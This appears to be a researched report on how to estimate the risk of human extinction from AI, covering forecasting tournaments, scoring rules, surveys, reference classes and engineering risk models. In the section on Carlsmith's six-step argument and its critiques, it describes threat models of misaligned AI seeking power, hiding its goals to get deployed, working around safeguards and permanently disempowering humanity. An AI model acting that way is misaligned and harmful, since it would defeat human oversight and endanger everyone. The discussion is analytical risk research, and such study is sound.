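More answers will come in 2030. One question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. The extinction question for 2030 will provide almost no evidence of accuracy. Forecasts on it can be scored only if humanity survives, and then the median expert, who said 0.02%, will get a logarithmic penalty of 0.0002, and the median superforecaster, who said 0.0001%, will get 0.000001. Even survival to 2100 would be only about 3% more likely under the superforecasters' median forecast than under the experts'.

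### How many questions it takes to expose an inflated forecast

The extinction forecast can't be scored directly, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue that testing a forecaster on other rare events won't work either. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who both know the true probability of every event. F always states it. G does too unless it is below 1%, in which case G says 1%, even for an event with a true chance of one in a million. Although F is more accurate, Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that F would need about a hundred million forecasts to have a 95% chance of outscoring G with the logarithmic score, and about a trillion with the Brier score. They conclude that a habit of overestimating tail risks, outcomes of very low probability and very large harm, is "simply empirically undetectable".

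The calculation assumes that F and G answer different questions, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1. Only one question in a hundred then has a true probability under 1%, where G goes wrong, and each of those errors worsens G's score only slightly. Chance outcomes on the other questions affect both forecasters' total scores far more, so it takes a hundred million questions to detect the difference between them.

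A better test would give F and G the same questions. Luck in how events turn out would then affect both their scores, and it would cancel out of the comparison wherever their forecasts agree. *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (2020) compares forecasters within each question because people who choose their own questions can get a good Brier score by picking easy ones. An examiner can also ask only about rare events.

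The following calculation is original to this report, but it breaks down score differences the same way Serafini and colleagues do. Let the true probabilities p be spread evenly between 0 and e = 0.01. Forecaster F states p, and forecaster G always states e. Let D be G's logarithmic penalty minus F's on one question, so that a positive D favors F.

- If the event happens, which has probability p, then D = ln(p/e). This is negative, because G gave the event a higher chance.
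- If it does not happen, D = ln((1 − p)/(1 − e)), which is very nearly e − p. This is positive but small.

Now write u = p/e, which is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Dropping terms in e², the average and the variance of D over all questions are:

Mean of D ≈ e ∫ u ln u du + e ∫ (1 − u) du = −e/4 + e/2 = e/4

Variance of D ≈ e ∫ u (ln u)² du = e/4

After N questions F's lead averages Ne/4, with a standard deviation of √(Ne/4). For F to be ahead with 95% probability, the average lead must be about 1.645 standard deviations:

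Ne/4 = 1.645 × √(Ne/4), so N = 1.645² × 4/e ≈ 1,100

The bell-curve approximation slightly underestimates the number of questions needed, because only five or six of those 1,100 events would happen. A more exact calculation gives about 1,400. The same method gives roughly 800 questions for the Brier score, instead of a trillion. If F and G shared questions but kept the original mix of probabilities from 0 to 1, they would need about 110,000 for the logarithmic score. So the hundred million is mostly due to giving the two forecasters different questions.

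An example closer to the AI debate needs even fewer questions. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of many independent events whose true chance is one in a million. If 1% were right, about three of the first 300 events should happen, and the chance of none happening would be only about 5%. Seeing none in 300 would therefore be evidence that the forecasts are too high.

However, the number of questions needed grows as the probabilities shrink. An examiner would need about eleven million questions to catch a forecaster who never gives a probability below one in a million. The events must also be independent, since a single war could settle dozens of questions at once. Still, thousands of questions about rare events exist. Seismologists divide a region into small squares and forecast whether an earthquake will strike each one. In the days before the 2009 earthquake at L'Aquila in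 Italy, the estimated chance of an earthquake above magnitude 5.5 in the area was around one in a thousand. In remarks published by the US Holocaust Memorial Museum, the political scientist Jeffrey Friedman said that geopolitical forecasters gained most from stating precise numbers when the probabilities were very small.

A thousand shared questions could show whether the tournament participants who gave high risks for AI, pandemics and nuclear war alike overestimate every small probability. But a forecaster might do well on questions about earthquakes and coups and still be wrong by a factor of a thousand about AI alone. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a forecaster who has called many elections correctly and then announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year, which nobody would believe. This objection still applies after the correction, so the harder problem is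 whether skill at predicting familiar events carries over to an unprecedented one.

### Scoring forecasters against each other

The 2022 tournament used reciprocal scoring for its long-range questions. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes dividing forecasters with strong records into two separate groups and offering each person a prize for closely predicting the other group's median.

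Rewarding forecasters for agreeing with each other does not obviously produce honest or good forecasts. Karger and colleagues give the example of Anna, Bob and Charlie, who must forecast how many people pandemics will kill in the next century and who win only if all three give the same number. They could all write 0 without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious work. In each case, nobody gains by being the only one to change their answer. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the serious work, their best chance of matching her is to do it too. This also requires that people who do the work expect each other to reach the same answer.

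A more general version of the argument gives each forecaster this payoff, where f is the forecast, θ the truth, m the average of everyone's forecasts and C(e) the cost of effort (e here stands for effort, not for the 1% floor above):

−α(f − θ)² − π(f − m)² − C(e)

The first term represents the forecaster's own wish to be right, and π is the size of the prize for being close to the other forecasts. In this model, each person's research gives a signal that is right on average, so a forecaster's best guess about the others' forecasts is also their best guess about the truth. But if everyone's evidence is biased in the same direction, they will agree on a wrong answer and still win the prizes.

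Karger and colleagues tested reciprocal scoring on questions whose answers could be checked. In June 2021 they asked 1,284 online participants to predict Covid-19 cases, the weather, oil prices and similar quantities about three and a half weeks ahead. They offered one group $100 for being the most accurate, another group $100 for coming closest to the predictions of a panel of superforecasters, and a control group $100 by lottery. On the main measure, the first two groups were about equally accurate and both beat the control group. On another measure, which used each person's full range of predictions, the reciprocal scoring group did slightly worse than the group rewarded for accuracy.

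*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) points out that this experiment did not quite test reciprocal scoring. The participants were predicting an expert panel rather than peers who were also predicting them, so the experiment could not show whether two groups trying to guess each other's estimates still base their own on the facts. In Karger and colleagues' other study, which was closer to the real procedure, two teams of a dozen proven forecasters predicted each other's estimates of how 13 government policies would affect deaths from Covid-19. The teams converged on recommendations that the organizers considered sound in hindsight.

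Karger and colleagues acknowledge that the method is "not knave-proof". Participants might be lazy or collude with a friend in the other group. They might ignore something they know because they doubt the others know it, or shade their answers toward a bias they expect in the others. Anonymous teams and visible discussion can help with most of these problems. To prevent shading toward an expected bias, they rely on choosing people with strong records, whom others will expect to be unbiased. For extinction, this again raises the question of whether a record on ordinary events is evidence of accuracy.

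Narayanan and Kapoor doubt the method for a similar reason. It works only if more effort brings forecasters closer to the truth and if they have no easier way to guess each other's answers. Narayanan and Kapoor think there is little evidence about AI extinction for forecasters to find, however hard they work. Anyone in a future tournament could also start from the 2022 medians, which are now public, and adjust them slightly. Answers would then cluster more tightly even if forecasters had learned nothing new about the risk.

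The 2022 results also show some sign of trouble. The organizers found that the participants most worried about AI overestimated how high other people's long-range forecasts would be. This lowered their reciprocal scores, which may partly explain why people who scored well gave lower risk estimates. But participants who misjudged their colleagues' forecasts could still be right about AI. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock defend reciprocal scoring for this subject but allow that the gains may be modest and limited to planning one to five years ahead. They argue that even these gains would save many lives in expectation.

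### Wording and willing respondents

If accuracy can't be checked, an estimate should at least stay much the same when the wording changes, but the public's estimates don't. The tournament's organizers asked 912 college graduates for the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median answer was 2%. In a follow-up, they gave people from the same sample some examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning, and asked them to complete the phrase "1 in X". The median answer was 1 in 30 million, about 600,000 times lower.

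The follow-up changed both the answer format and the examples, so nobody can tell which had the larger effect. A percentage scale suggests whole numbers from 1 to 99, while a list that includes a newborn's 1-in-10-million chance of becoming president suggests very small probabilities. Neither answer is good evidence of what the respondents believe, and many of them probably had no settled belief to report.

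AI Impacts replies in its *FAQ* that asking for percentages probably did not distort the results of its survey of AI researchers. A researcher who meant 0.0001% and felt obliged to enter a whole number would write 0 or 1, not 5. Many respondents also gave 10% or 50%, which are unlikely to be attempts to express a tiny number. Those who had thought a lot about the subject had had more time to notice a mistake, yet they gave similar or slightly higher figures than those who had not. The reply deals well with rounding, but less well with the possibility that the percentage format shapes the judgment itself. Giving a random half of the researchers the "1 in X" version would test this.

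People are also more likely to agree with an answer suggested to them than to think of it themselves. Rethink Priorities (2024) describes surveys in which the Existential Risk Observatory asked Americans and Dutch people to name the three most likely causes of human extinction by 2100. About 7% of the Americans and 11% of the Dutch mentioned AI. Yet in a July 2023 poll, 70% of American voters agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. A voter can agree with that statement without having thought of AI as a threat before. A later survey with open questions, *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*, suggests that awareness has grown, but its author calls the method rough and doesn't consider the 24% very meaningful by itself.

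Who chooses to answer can matter even more. In March 2026 the physicist Greg Kestin interviewed Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, at a public event at Harvard about Soares' book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the views of 89 of the roughly 180 people present, before and after the event. Kestin and Soares used AI Impacts' main question and added the assumption that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded. Before the event the median answer was between 40% and 60%, compared with the AI researchers' 5% in 2023.

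Kestin and Soares acknowledge that people who attend a talk with such a title are not typical, and that their extra assumption may have raised the answers. About an hour later, the median had risen to the 60–80% range. Of the 15 people who knew only a little about the subject, nine had raised their estimates and none had lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, two had lowered their estimates and none had raised them. Nothing had happened to AI during that hour, so newcomers may have learned from the arguments or felt some pressure to agree with the speaker, and the survey can't separate the two.

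AI Impacts has a much better defense against self-selection. About 15% of the researchers it contacted in 2023 took part, which it considers normal for a survey of this size. Its invitation described the topic as the future of AI progress and did not mention risk. About 95% of those who started the survey finished it, so few can have quit over the questions about extinction. AI Impacts concedes that people who work on AI safety are probably more likely to respond, but the median estimate stayed at 5% when it counted only respondents who had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines.

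That last result makes it very unlikely that activists produced the 5%, although it can't show what the 85% who never replied think. Even a 100% response rate wouldn't remove a bias that Narayanan and Kapoor suspect in the whole profession. People often go into AI research because they believe it can change the world, and someone who believes that will more easily imagine the change being terrible. The two suspect a similar bias among forecasters, some of whom may have been drawn to forecasting partly by worry about AI.

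### What a number commits a forecaster to

Molly Hickman, who worked for the Forecasting Research Institute before joining the forecasting site Metaculus, responded to Narayanan and Kapoor by asking what people would use instead of numbers. Someone who calls a risk "negligible" is also making a forecast, but readers will interpret the word differently and nobody can score it. People who state probabilities stake their reputations on them, because others can see who keeps being surprised by AI progress and give their views less weight.

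Her best example is the war in Ukraine. In December 2021 Metaculus asked whether Russia would invade before 2023. The site's combined forecast was 34% by December 15, 45% on January 28 and 70% on February 11, while some commentators were still writing that there would be no invasion. Russia invaded on February 24, and anyone can now compare the forecasts with the headlines.

But the extinction question won't be settled in eleven weeks, as that one was. Hickman's accountability therefore applies mainly to nearer-term claims about AI, and Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to it there, since they too want forecasts of AI milestones and economic effects. She sensibly suggests that a poor record on AI progress should reduce trust in someone's view of the long-run danger, but the tournament's results so far don't support this.

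A forecaster's numerical estimates can at least be checked for consistency with each other without waiting to see what happens. Hickman unintentionally gives an example of inconsistent estimates. She imagines a skeptic who puts existential risk from AI at one in a million and gives a 1% chance to an AI-enabled cyberattack that shuts down the American power grid for a day. If the attack happened, the skeptic might raise his estimate of existential risk to one in a thousand. These three numbers can't all be right. A 1% chance of the attack, followed by a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe, already comes to one in 100,000, ten times the skeptic's total. Given his first two numbers, his estimate after the attack could be at most one in 10,000. If he had said only that he wasn't worried but would become more concerned after such an attack, nobody could have found the mistake. A congressional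 committee could question a witness in the same way, although estimates that are consistent with each other could still all be wrong.

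## Estimates built from past cases and from chains of argument

An astronomer testifying to a committee about asteroids can give consistent estimates that are also based on past impacts. *AI as Normal Technology* explains that scientists have observed thousands of small impacts, and that impacts become rarer in a regular way as their energy grows. If impacts with ten times the energy are, say, eight times rarer throughout the observed range, scientists can extend the pattern to impacts larger than any they have seen. They can also estimate how much energy would cause a global catastrophe. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) cites an expert estimate of about one in a billion per year for a large impact.

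Even this method leaves out whether people would manage to deflect the asteroid, which, as titotal points out, nobody can reliably estimate. But asteroids follow known physical laws and don't adapt to human defenses. Astronomers can also search the sky for dangerous ones, as Congress has told NASA to do.

Researchers have data on terrorist attacks but no physical laws to predict them with. They catalogued over 13,000 attacks across fifty years and found that attacks become steadily rarer as the death toll rises. titotal extended their trend line to the whole human race and got a 3 in a billion chance that terrorists cause extinction within fifty years, but advises readers not to take the number very seriously. The data span a thousandfold range of death tolls, and the extrapolation goes beyond it by another factor of ten million. The exponent that sets the steepness of the line also varied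 between 1.5 and 3 over the period, and that difference alone changes the extrapolated answer by a factor of about thirty billion.

AI has caused too few deaths to establish a trend, and a chatbot's error may not be a small version of losing control of a superintelligence in the way that a small asteroid impact is a small version of a large one. There is no physical model of the damage either. *AI as Normal Technology* describes attempts to predict how much computation human-level AI will need by assuming that it needs about as much as a human brain, and then making further assumptions about how much a brain uses. If those assumptions were right, they would help predict when such AI will arrive, but not whether people could control it. Unlike asteroids, companies and governments would also react to a growing danger, which could reduce or increase it.

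### Which past cases resemble AI

Without small versions of the same event, a forecaster can look for a set of different events that are similar enough, called a reference class. *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (Freitas-Groff, 2023) gathers several reference classes for AI that surpasses humans in general. The table gives his estimates over fifty years.

| Past cases | What he counted | Range | Weighted mean |
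|---|---|---|---|
| Species facing a more capable newcomer | Share that went extinct, such as large animals after humans arrived | 0 to 67% | 6.7% |
| Inventions that seemed threatening | Chance that one causes human extinction, given that none has | 0.6% to 6.3% | 3.9% |
| Consumer products | Share with a serious defect, such as recalled cars and withdrawn drugs | Near 0 to 58.5% | 2.3% |
| AI systems so far | Serious incidents, extrapolated to eight billion deaths | 0 to 0.10% | 0.07% |
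| Other alleged extinction threats | Chance of extinction from asteroids, supernovas, bioweapons and so on | 0 to 0.06% | 0.005% |

The comparison with species gives the highest mean and is the one people use most often to argue that AI is dangerous. It assumes that greater intelligence tends to bring control over other species, but Joseph Carlsmith, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, observes that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice and have never controlled what happens to mice. More importantly, he adds, chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution, while humans will shape many aspects of AI's development.

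Industrial revolutions changed how nearly everyone lived without causing human extinction, so they are evidence about how much AI might transform society. Freitas-Groff estimates that a major invention has between a 1% and 18% chance of proving transformative, depending on how he counts, but this range does not measure the probability of disaster.

Technological accidents are closer to what people fear, but the product figures in the table reveal little about AI risk. They range from almost nothing to more than half because a faulty car part and a fatal drug both count as defects. Neither is much like an AI that resists correction. Larger disasters are a little more informative. *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* counts 11 events that each killed at least 1% of the world's population within a decade. Disasters on that scale are therefore less unusual than they sound, but counting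 them can't show whether AI will cause the next one.

Narayanan and Kapoor object that animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents are not evidence of whether people will develop superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Freitas-Groff accepts that his figures are rough and offers them as a starting point for debate. His estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2070 ranges from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how he combines the classes. He finds this useful because it shows what someone has to rely on to reach a high or low number. An estimate near 1 in 6, for example, relies heavily on what humans did to other animals. This is a good way to question a witness, but the range is so wide that whoever chooses the class can choose the number.

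### Why survival so far says little

AI most obviously belongs among the threatening inventions, and humanity has survived all of those. This is weaker evidence than it sounds. If s is the probability of extinction that someone would have assigned to such an invention before looking at history, and n is the number of inventions survived since, a simple way to learn from the record gives the next one a probability of

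s / (n + 1)

Freitas-Groff starts from s = 50%, a conventional choice for someone who claims to know nothing. His lowest estimate, 0.61%, comes from counting 81 inventions. Someone who started from 1% and looked at the same 81 would end at 0.012%. The record divides both starting points by 82, so two people who disagreed by a factor of fifty beforehand still do afterward. The count is also debatable, and grouping the inventions into about seven categories raises his estimate to 6.3%.

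Surviving those 81 inventions also does not rule out a fairly high risk. If each had carried a 5.5% chance of extinction, humanity would still have had a 1% chance of surviving them all.

Humanity's long survival limits how high the natural risk of extinction could plausibly be. Humans have existed for roughly 300,000 years, and if nature had a 1-in-10,000 chance of wiping them out each year, the odds of lasting this long would be about one in ten trillion. But no superintelligence existed in that time, so the record can't be used to estimate the risk from one. Survival is also problematic as evidence because, however dangerous the past was, only a species that survived could look back at its record.

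### Carlsmith's six steps

A forecaster can also split the feared event into steps and estimate the probability of each, rather than look for a similar past event. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) uses this method to estimate the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2070 from AI systems that have the wrong goals and seek power, because power helps with almost any goal. Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened, so multiplying the probabilities gives the chance of the whole chain. The last two columns hold invented answers from a less worried and a more worried reader.

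| Step | Carlsmith | Less worried | More worried |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. People can affordably build AI that beats the best humans at tasks such as research or strategy, makes plans, and understands what power would let it do | 65% | 50% | 80% |
| 2. They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 60% | 90% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20% | 60% |
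| 4. Some systems in use do seek power, and cause over $1 trillion in damage | 65% | 40% | 80% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 20% | 60% |
| 6. That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 90% | 95% |
| All six | 5.1% | 0.4% | 20% |

Each reader stays within 25 percentage points of Carlsmith on every step, yet the two readers' totals differ by a factor of about 46. Carlsmith's own low and high values gave results from about 1% to about 40%. He reports that even his central estimate moves between 1% and 10%, depending partly on his mood.

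Carlsmith's 65% for step 1 is his own forecast of AI progress. He does not defend it in the report and invites readers to substitute theirs. He assigns 80% to step 2 because the ability to plan looks useful for many jobs, and keeps 20% for the possibility that collections of specialized systems do those jobs just as well. He is most torn about step 3. Developers select systems that perform well on tests, without directly controlling or understanding the goals those systems acquire. But training against visible power-seeking might help a lot, and he thinks only systems with a particular pattern of incentives would hide their goals to get deployed.

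If step 4 fails, he expects it will be largely because smaller incidents have already frightened people into acting. Step 5 requires the damage to grow from a trillion dollars, the cost of about six Hurricane Katrinas, to the disempowerment of everyone. AI systems might need money, computing power, automated factories and people willing to work for them to get that far, while other people tried to stop them. He admits that he hasn't thought very much about step 6.

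In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. Bates found no published changes to the probabilities of the individual steps. Faster AI progress alone would not account for the increase, because even raising step 1 to 100% brings the product of the six steps to only 7.9%.

Splitting the argument into steps makes parts of it easier to investigate. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) maps Carlsmith's steps to related claims, including that some AI systems will know that they are AI and whether they are still in training. Researchers can look for evidence of that claim in existing systems, but they can't do the same for his overall estimate of 5%.

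### How a chain can mislead in both directions

In 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. He reasoned that Trump had to survive six more stages and had a 50% chance at each. Trump won. titotal thinks Silver's most likely mistake was ignoring how closely the stages were connected, since a candidate who gets through the early stages has probably shown the strengths needed for the rest.

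The same mistake would make an estimate of AI risk too low. Suppose that three steps each have a 50% chance overall, but all depend on whether alignment is hard. There is a 50% chance that it is hard, in which case each step has a 90% chance. If it is easy, each has a 10% chance. Multiplying the three 50% chances gives 12.5%, but the true chance of all three steps happening is 36.5%. Carlsmith asks people to estimate each step assuming that the earlier ones have happened. This would prevent the error if people could do it, but he doubts that they can fully imagine a world where those steps have happened.

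Chains also leave out other routes to the same outcome. Carlsmith's covers only AI that seeks power in unintended ways, not AI that hands lasting control to a dictator. Even power-seeking AI could skip one of his steps, for example if scientists built it out of curiosity when nobody had a strong incentive to. He would add a percentage point or two for cases that skip a step. Four independent routes with a 5% risk each would give a combined risk of 18.5%.

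People may hesitate to call any step nearly certain, so an author can also lower the final estimate by adding more steps. Carlsmith tested for this by rewriting his argument in three steps, and again got about 5%. This is a weak check, as he acknowledges, because he was already used to thinking in six steps.

But a chain can also make a catastrophe look too likely, because each step sounds reasonable and a reader may not notice how much it assumes. *What would power-seeking misaligned AGI actually do?* uses evolutionary biology and game theory to challenge the premise that a powerful AI with the wrong goals would turn against people. It argues that powerful agents often end up cooperating with or avoiding each other, so such an AI would be quite unlikely to subjugate or eradicate humans. A reader who found this convincing and cut step 5 from 40% to 4% would lower Carlsmith's total to 0.5%.

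Carlsmith has a similar doubt about the whole story, which feels to him like "a very specific way things could go". He suspects that such visions of the future are generally wrong. He also notes that most people he discusses the subject with already worry about it.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, use a chain of argument without attaching numbers to its steps. In their analysis, for humanity to be eliminated, a failure involving AI has to cause real harm, spread widely, defeat attempts to stop it and then defeat attempts to recover. Each step needs its own evidence. Showing that AI could black out a continent, for instance, would not show that the survivors couldn't rebuild.

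They also describe a chain with no disaster in it, in which people hand more and more decisions to AI, gradually lose their influence, and finally lose any realistic way of getting it back. Carlsmith's six steps would not cover this if no AI ever sought power.

Sienicki and Sienicki call their method failure-mode analysis, but unlike engineers analysing specific hazards, they do not score how often each failure occurs. They also decline to estimate a probability of extinction. A legislator could use their work to see which safeguard might break which chain, but not to decide whether AI risk deserves more money than pandemic risk.

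### Bates's simulation and the dispute over averages

Carlsmith's critics and supporters can at least put their own numbers into his steps. Bates asked 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk to do this with a modified version of the chain. The questions covered no fixed period and assumed that someone builds artificial general intelligence. Multiplying the average answers gave an 18.7% risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI. When Bates asked for the overall risk directly, the average answer was 23.2%.

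Bates then ran 5,000 simulations. Each picked one respondent's answer at random for every step and multiplied the answers together. The risk was below 3% in about half of the simulations and 50% or more in about 5%. Low results are common because one low answer makes the whole product low, and the other answers can't offset it because none can exceed 100%. For example, four answers of 60% and one of 10% give a risk of 1.3%.

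The headline figure of 1.6% depends on how Bates averaged these results. The method was to convert each probability to odds, take the average on a logarithmic scale and convert back, which statisticians call the geometric mean of the odds. The ordinary mean of the same simulations is about 9.7%. (The 18.7% is higher than both because Bates also averaged the answers to each step through their odds, which gives extra weight to people who were nearly certain.)

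As a simpler case, suppose that half of a company's 200 ferries have sound hulls and a 1% chance of sinking, while the other half have cracked hulls and a 50% chance. About 51 ferries will sink, so a passenger who can't tell them apart faces a risk of 25.5%, the ordinary mean of the two probabilities. The geometric mean of the odds gives 9.1%, which badly underestimates the danger.

If Bates's simulations represent different ways the world might be, as the essay says, then the overall risk can't be 1.6%, because the 5% of worlds where the risk is at least 50% contribute at least 2.5 percentage points by themselves.

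Averaging odds is defensible when several people estimate the same thing, since each has already allowed for their own uncertainty. But the simulated results combine different people's answers, such as one person's view of alignment and another's view of whether humans could contain a misbehaving AI. Someone pessimistic about one step may well be pessimistic about others, and picking answers at random loses that connection. The ordinary mean is the better summary for a legislator who needs the expected harm, although it still has all the survey's weaknesses.

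Bates cares less about the 1.6% than about the spread, and recommends spending more to find out whether our world is one of the safe ones or one of the dangerous ones. The survey suggests investigating whether a dangerous AI would go on to disempower humanity. The 14 respondents who considered themselves at least marginally expert gave a 76% chance that it would, compared with 57% for all respondents, and this step accounts for most of the difference between the two groups. Bates's essay and Freitas-Groff's both won prizes in Open Philanthropy's 2023 contest, though the judges did not endorse every conclusion in them.

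### When the argument itself may be wrong

Any calculated risk assumes that the calculation is right. Ord and colleagues show how to correct for this. Let X be the catastrophe and let A mean that the argument behind the estimate is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

where P(X|A) is the probability of the catastrophe if the argument is sound. A risk report supplies only that one number.

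Suppose a company calculates that its new system has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a global catastrophe. Suppose also that there is a 1% chance that its argument contains a serious mistake, and that if it does, the chance of catastrophe is 1%. The possibility of a mistake then adds a risk of 0.01 × 0.01, or one in ten thousand, which is a hundred times what the company calculated. If a law set the limit at one in a million, the company's calculation could not show that it had complied.

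A 1% chance of a serious mistake is a reasonable assumption. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract 0.1% to 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received the scrutiny that the top ones do. Many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff get drug doses wrong about 1–2% of the time, even though lives depend on the arithmetic. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors.

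*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) raises the same problem for physics experiments, where the physicist Michelangelo Mangano has spoken of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. Nobody's reasoning is reliable enough to show that the actual chance of disaster is that low.

A second safety argument can help if it is independent of the first. If each has a 1% chance of being wrong, both are wrong in one case in ten thousand, and the total risk in the company's example drops to about two in a million. Real arguments are rarely fully independent, especially when the same engineers make both from the same tests.

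The correction mostly raises very low estimates, since almost any alternative is higher. It is a problem for someone who puts AI risk at one in a million because a single argument convinced them that AI can't escape control. Ord and colleagues expect it to make little difference to estimates around 10%, but they have in mind scientific arguments that are probably sound, and Carlsmith's is far more speculative. Narayanan and Kapoor point out in AI as Normal Technology that a model can't be used to estimate the chance that it is wrong, or the risk if it is, so a forecaster has to guess both. If a reader thinks there is an even chance that Carlsmith's argument is unsound, his 5% contributes only 2.5 percentage points to her estimate. Her total is then about 2.6% if she puts the risk in the unsound case at 0.1%, or 12.5% if she puts it at 20%, and Carlsmith's six steps don't help her choose.

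## Engineering risk models for bounded disasters

Like Carlsmith, engineers who assess nuclear reactors and aircraft multiply probabilities along a chain of steps, but they can measure many of those probabilities. Their method, probabilistic risk assessment, became prominent during the Apollo space program, according to *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025). Nuclear engineers now use it to find the sequences of events that could damage a reactor's core. Researchers have begun to build similar models for AI, and the most detailed ones cover cyberattacks.

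### How engineers estimate the chance of core damage

An assessment starts from an initiating event, something that upsets normal operation. Suppose a reactor loses grid power about once in 20 years (the figures in this example are invented). An event tree follows what could happen next and branches wherever a safety system might work or fail. Here the core overheats only if both backup generators fail and the operators don't restore power before the batteries run out.

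To find out how often both generators fail, engineers draw a fault tree, which works backward from a failure to the combinations of causes that could produce it. Suppose each generator fails to start 2% of the time. If the failures were independent, both would fail together 0.04% of the time. But the generators share a fuel tank, and contaminated fuel would stop both. If that happens 0.1% of the time, the chance of losing both is about 0.14%, most of it due to the fuel. With a 10% chance that the operators are too slow, the frequency of core damage is

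0.05 × 0.0014 × 0.1 = 0.000007 per year

or about once in 140,000 years. Nobody has run a reactor for that long, but technicians can start generators thousands of times and count the failures. The method also depends on somebody having thought of every important cause. An assessor who forgot the fuel tank would have arrived at once in 500,000 years.

Aviation regulators set limits on failure rates that test flights could not check directly. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) cites the American rule that failures which would prevent safe flight and landing must occur less than once per billion flight hours. A single aircraft would have to fly without a break for about 114,000 years to accumulate that many hours.

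### Why the method does not transfer directly to AI

An engineer can divide a power grid into generators, transformers and breakers, look up how often each one fails and combine the rates. Wisakanto and colleagues point out that nobody can divide a modern neural network this way. Its behavior also changes whenever the developer retrains it or releases a new version. And unlike a generator, a capable system might work around its safeguards and fail in a way that nobody included in the fault tree.

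Wisakanto and colleagues start from an AI system's capabilities, its knowledge, and its tools and access. Assessors trace how each could lead to harm in society. They estimate likelihood and severity in broad bands rather than exact figures, and write down their evidence and assumptions. The likelihood of a harmful scenario is the chance that the capability exists, times the chance that someone then misuses it, times the chance that harm follows.

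Broad bands show uncertainty that a falsely exact number hides, but multiplying them compounds that uncertainty, as in Carlsmith's chain. If an assessor can only place each of those three chances between 1% and 10%, their product could be anywhere from one in a million to one in a thousand.

AI companies mostly avoid this calculation. In the second International AI Safety Report, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. As Murray and colleagues explain, such frameworks set thresholds for what a model can do and attach safeguards to each one. The frameworks don't estimate how much harm to expect above or below a threshold, so a legislator can't use them to work out how much a safeguard lowers the risk.

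### A ransomware model, factor by factor

SaferAI, a research organization that works on AI risk management, has tried to supply such estimates for cyberattacks. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine models, from amateur phishing to espionage by a leading state. Each has the same form:

Expected damage per year = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

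The best-documented model is about ransomware, in which criminals copy a company's files, encrypt the originals and demand money. In the model, groups of about ten people break in through unpatched software exposed to the internet. They target companies with 75 to 250 employees and hope for an average ransom of around $100,000. Murray and colleagues first estimated the damage without AI, so that they could measure AI's contribution against it.

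Nobody publishes a census of ransomware gangs, so Murray and colleagues started from about 700 criminal groups and individuals who rent ransomware from larger operators. They assumed that 200 of these were groups of the right size, that 40% of those attacked companies of this size, and that 40% of the remainder both stole and encrypted data. They then applied industry figures suggesting that about 29% of attackers get in through a software vulnerability. This left about ten groups, with a plausible range from 1 to 40.

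They calculated that such a group has enough staff for about 150 attempts a year. Two other methods gave 350 and 400, and they settled on 200, with a range from 75 to 500. They then estimated the chance of success at each stage, assuming the earlier stages had succeeded. The last column shows the running product of their most likely values.

| Stage | Most likely chance of success | Range (5th to 95th percentile) | Attacks still succeeding |
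|---|---|---|---|
| Break in | 60% | 25–90% | 60% |
| Run malicious code | 50% | 20–90% | 30% |
| Gain administrator rights | 70% | 25–90% | 21% |
| Find important data and systems | 85% | 70–95% | 18% |
| Spread to other machines | 65% | 50–80% | 12% |
| Collect the data | 90% | 75–95% | 10% |
| Keep control from outside | 90% | 80–100% | 9% |
| Send the data out | 85% | 70–90% | 8% |
| Encrypt the files | 80% | 60–90% | 6.4% |
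| Get paid | 30% | 15–50% | 1.9% |

Ten groups making 200 attempts each would collect about 38 ransoms a year, or $3.8 million at $100,000 each. (The model itself counts economic damage, of which the ransom is only a part.)

Writing the model out lets an outsider find its weak points. For example, the estimates of 350 and 400 attempts both come from working backward from successful attacks, assuming that about 10% of attempts succeed technically, but the table's most likely values imply a rate of 6.4%. At that rate, the same reasoning gives roughly 550 and 630 attempts, both above the range Murray and colleagues chose.

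### What the experts added

Murray and colleagues next had to estimate how much AI changes each factor. Their indicators of AI's ability were two sets of hacking problems, one from security competitions and the other from real vulnerabilities that companies had paid people to find. Experts saw the hardest problem a hypothetical AI could solve and estimated, for example, how often attackers with that AI would break in.

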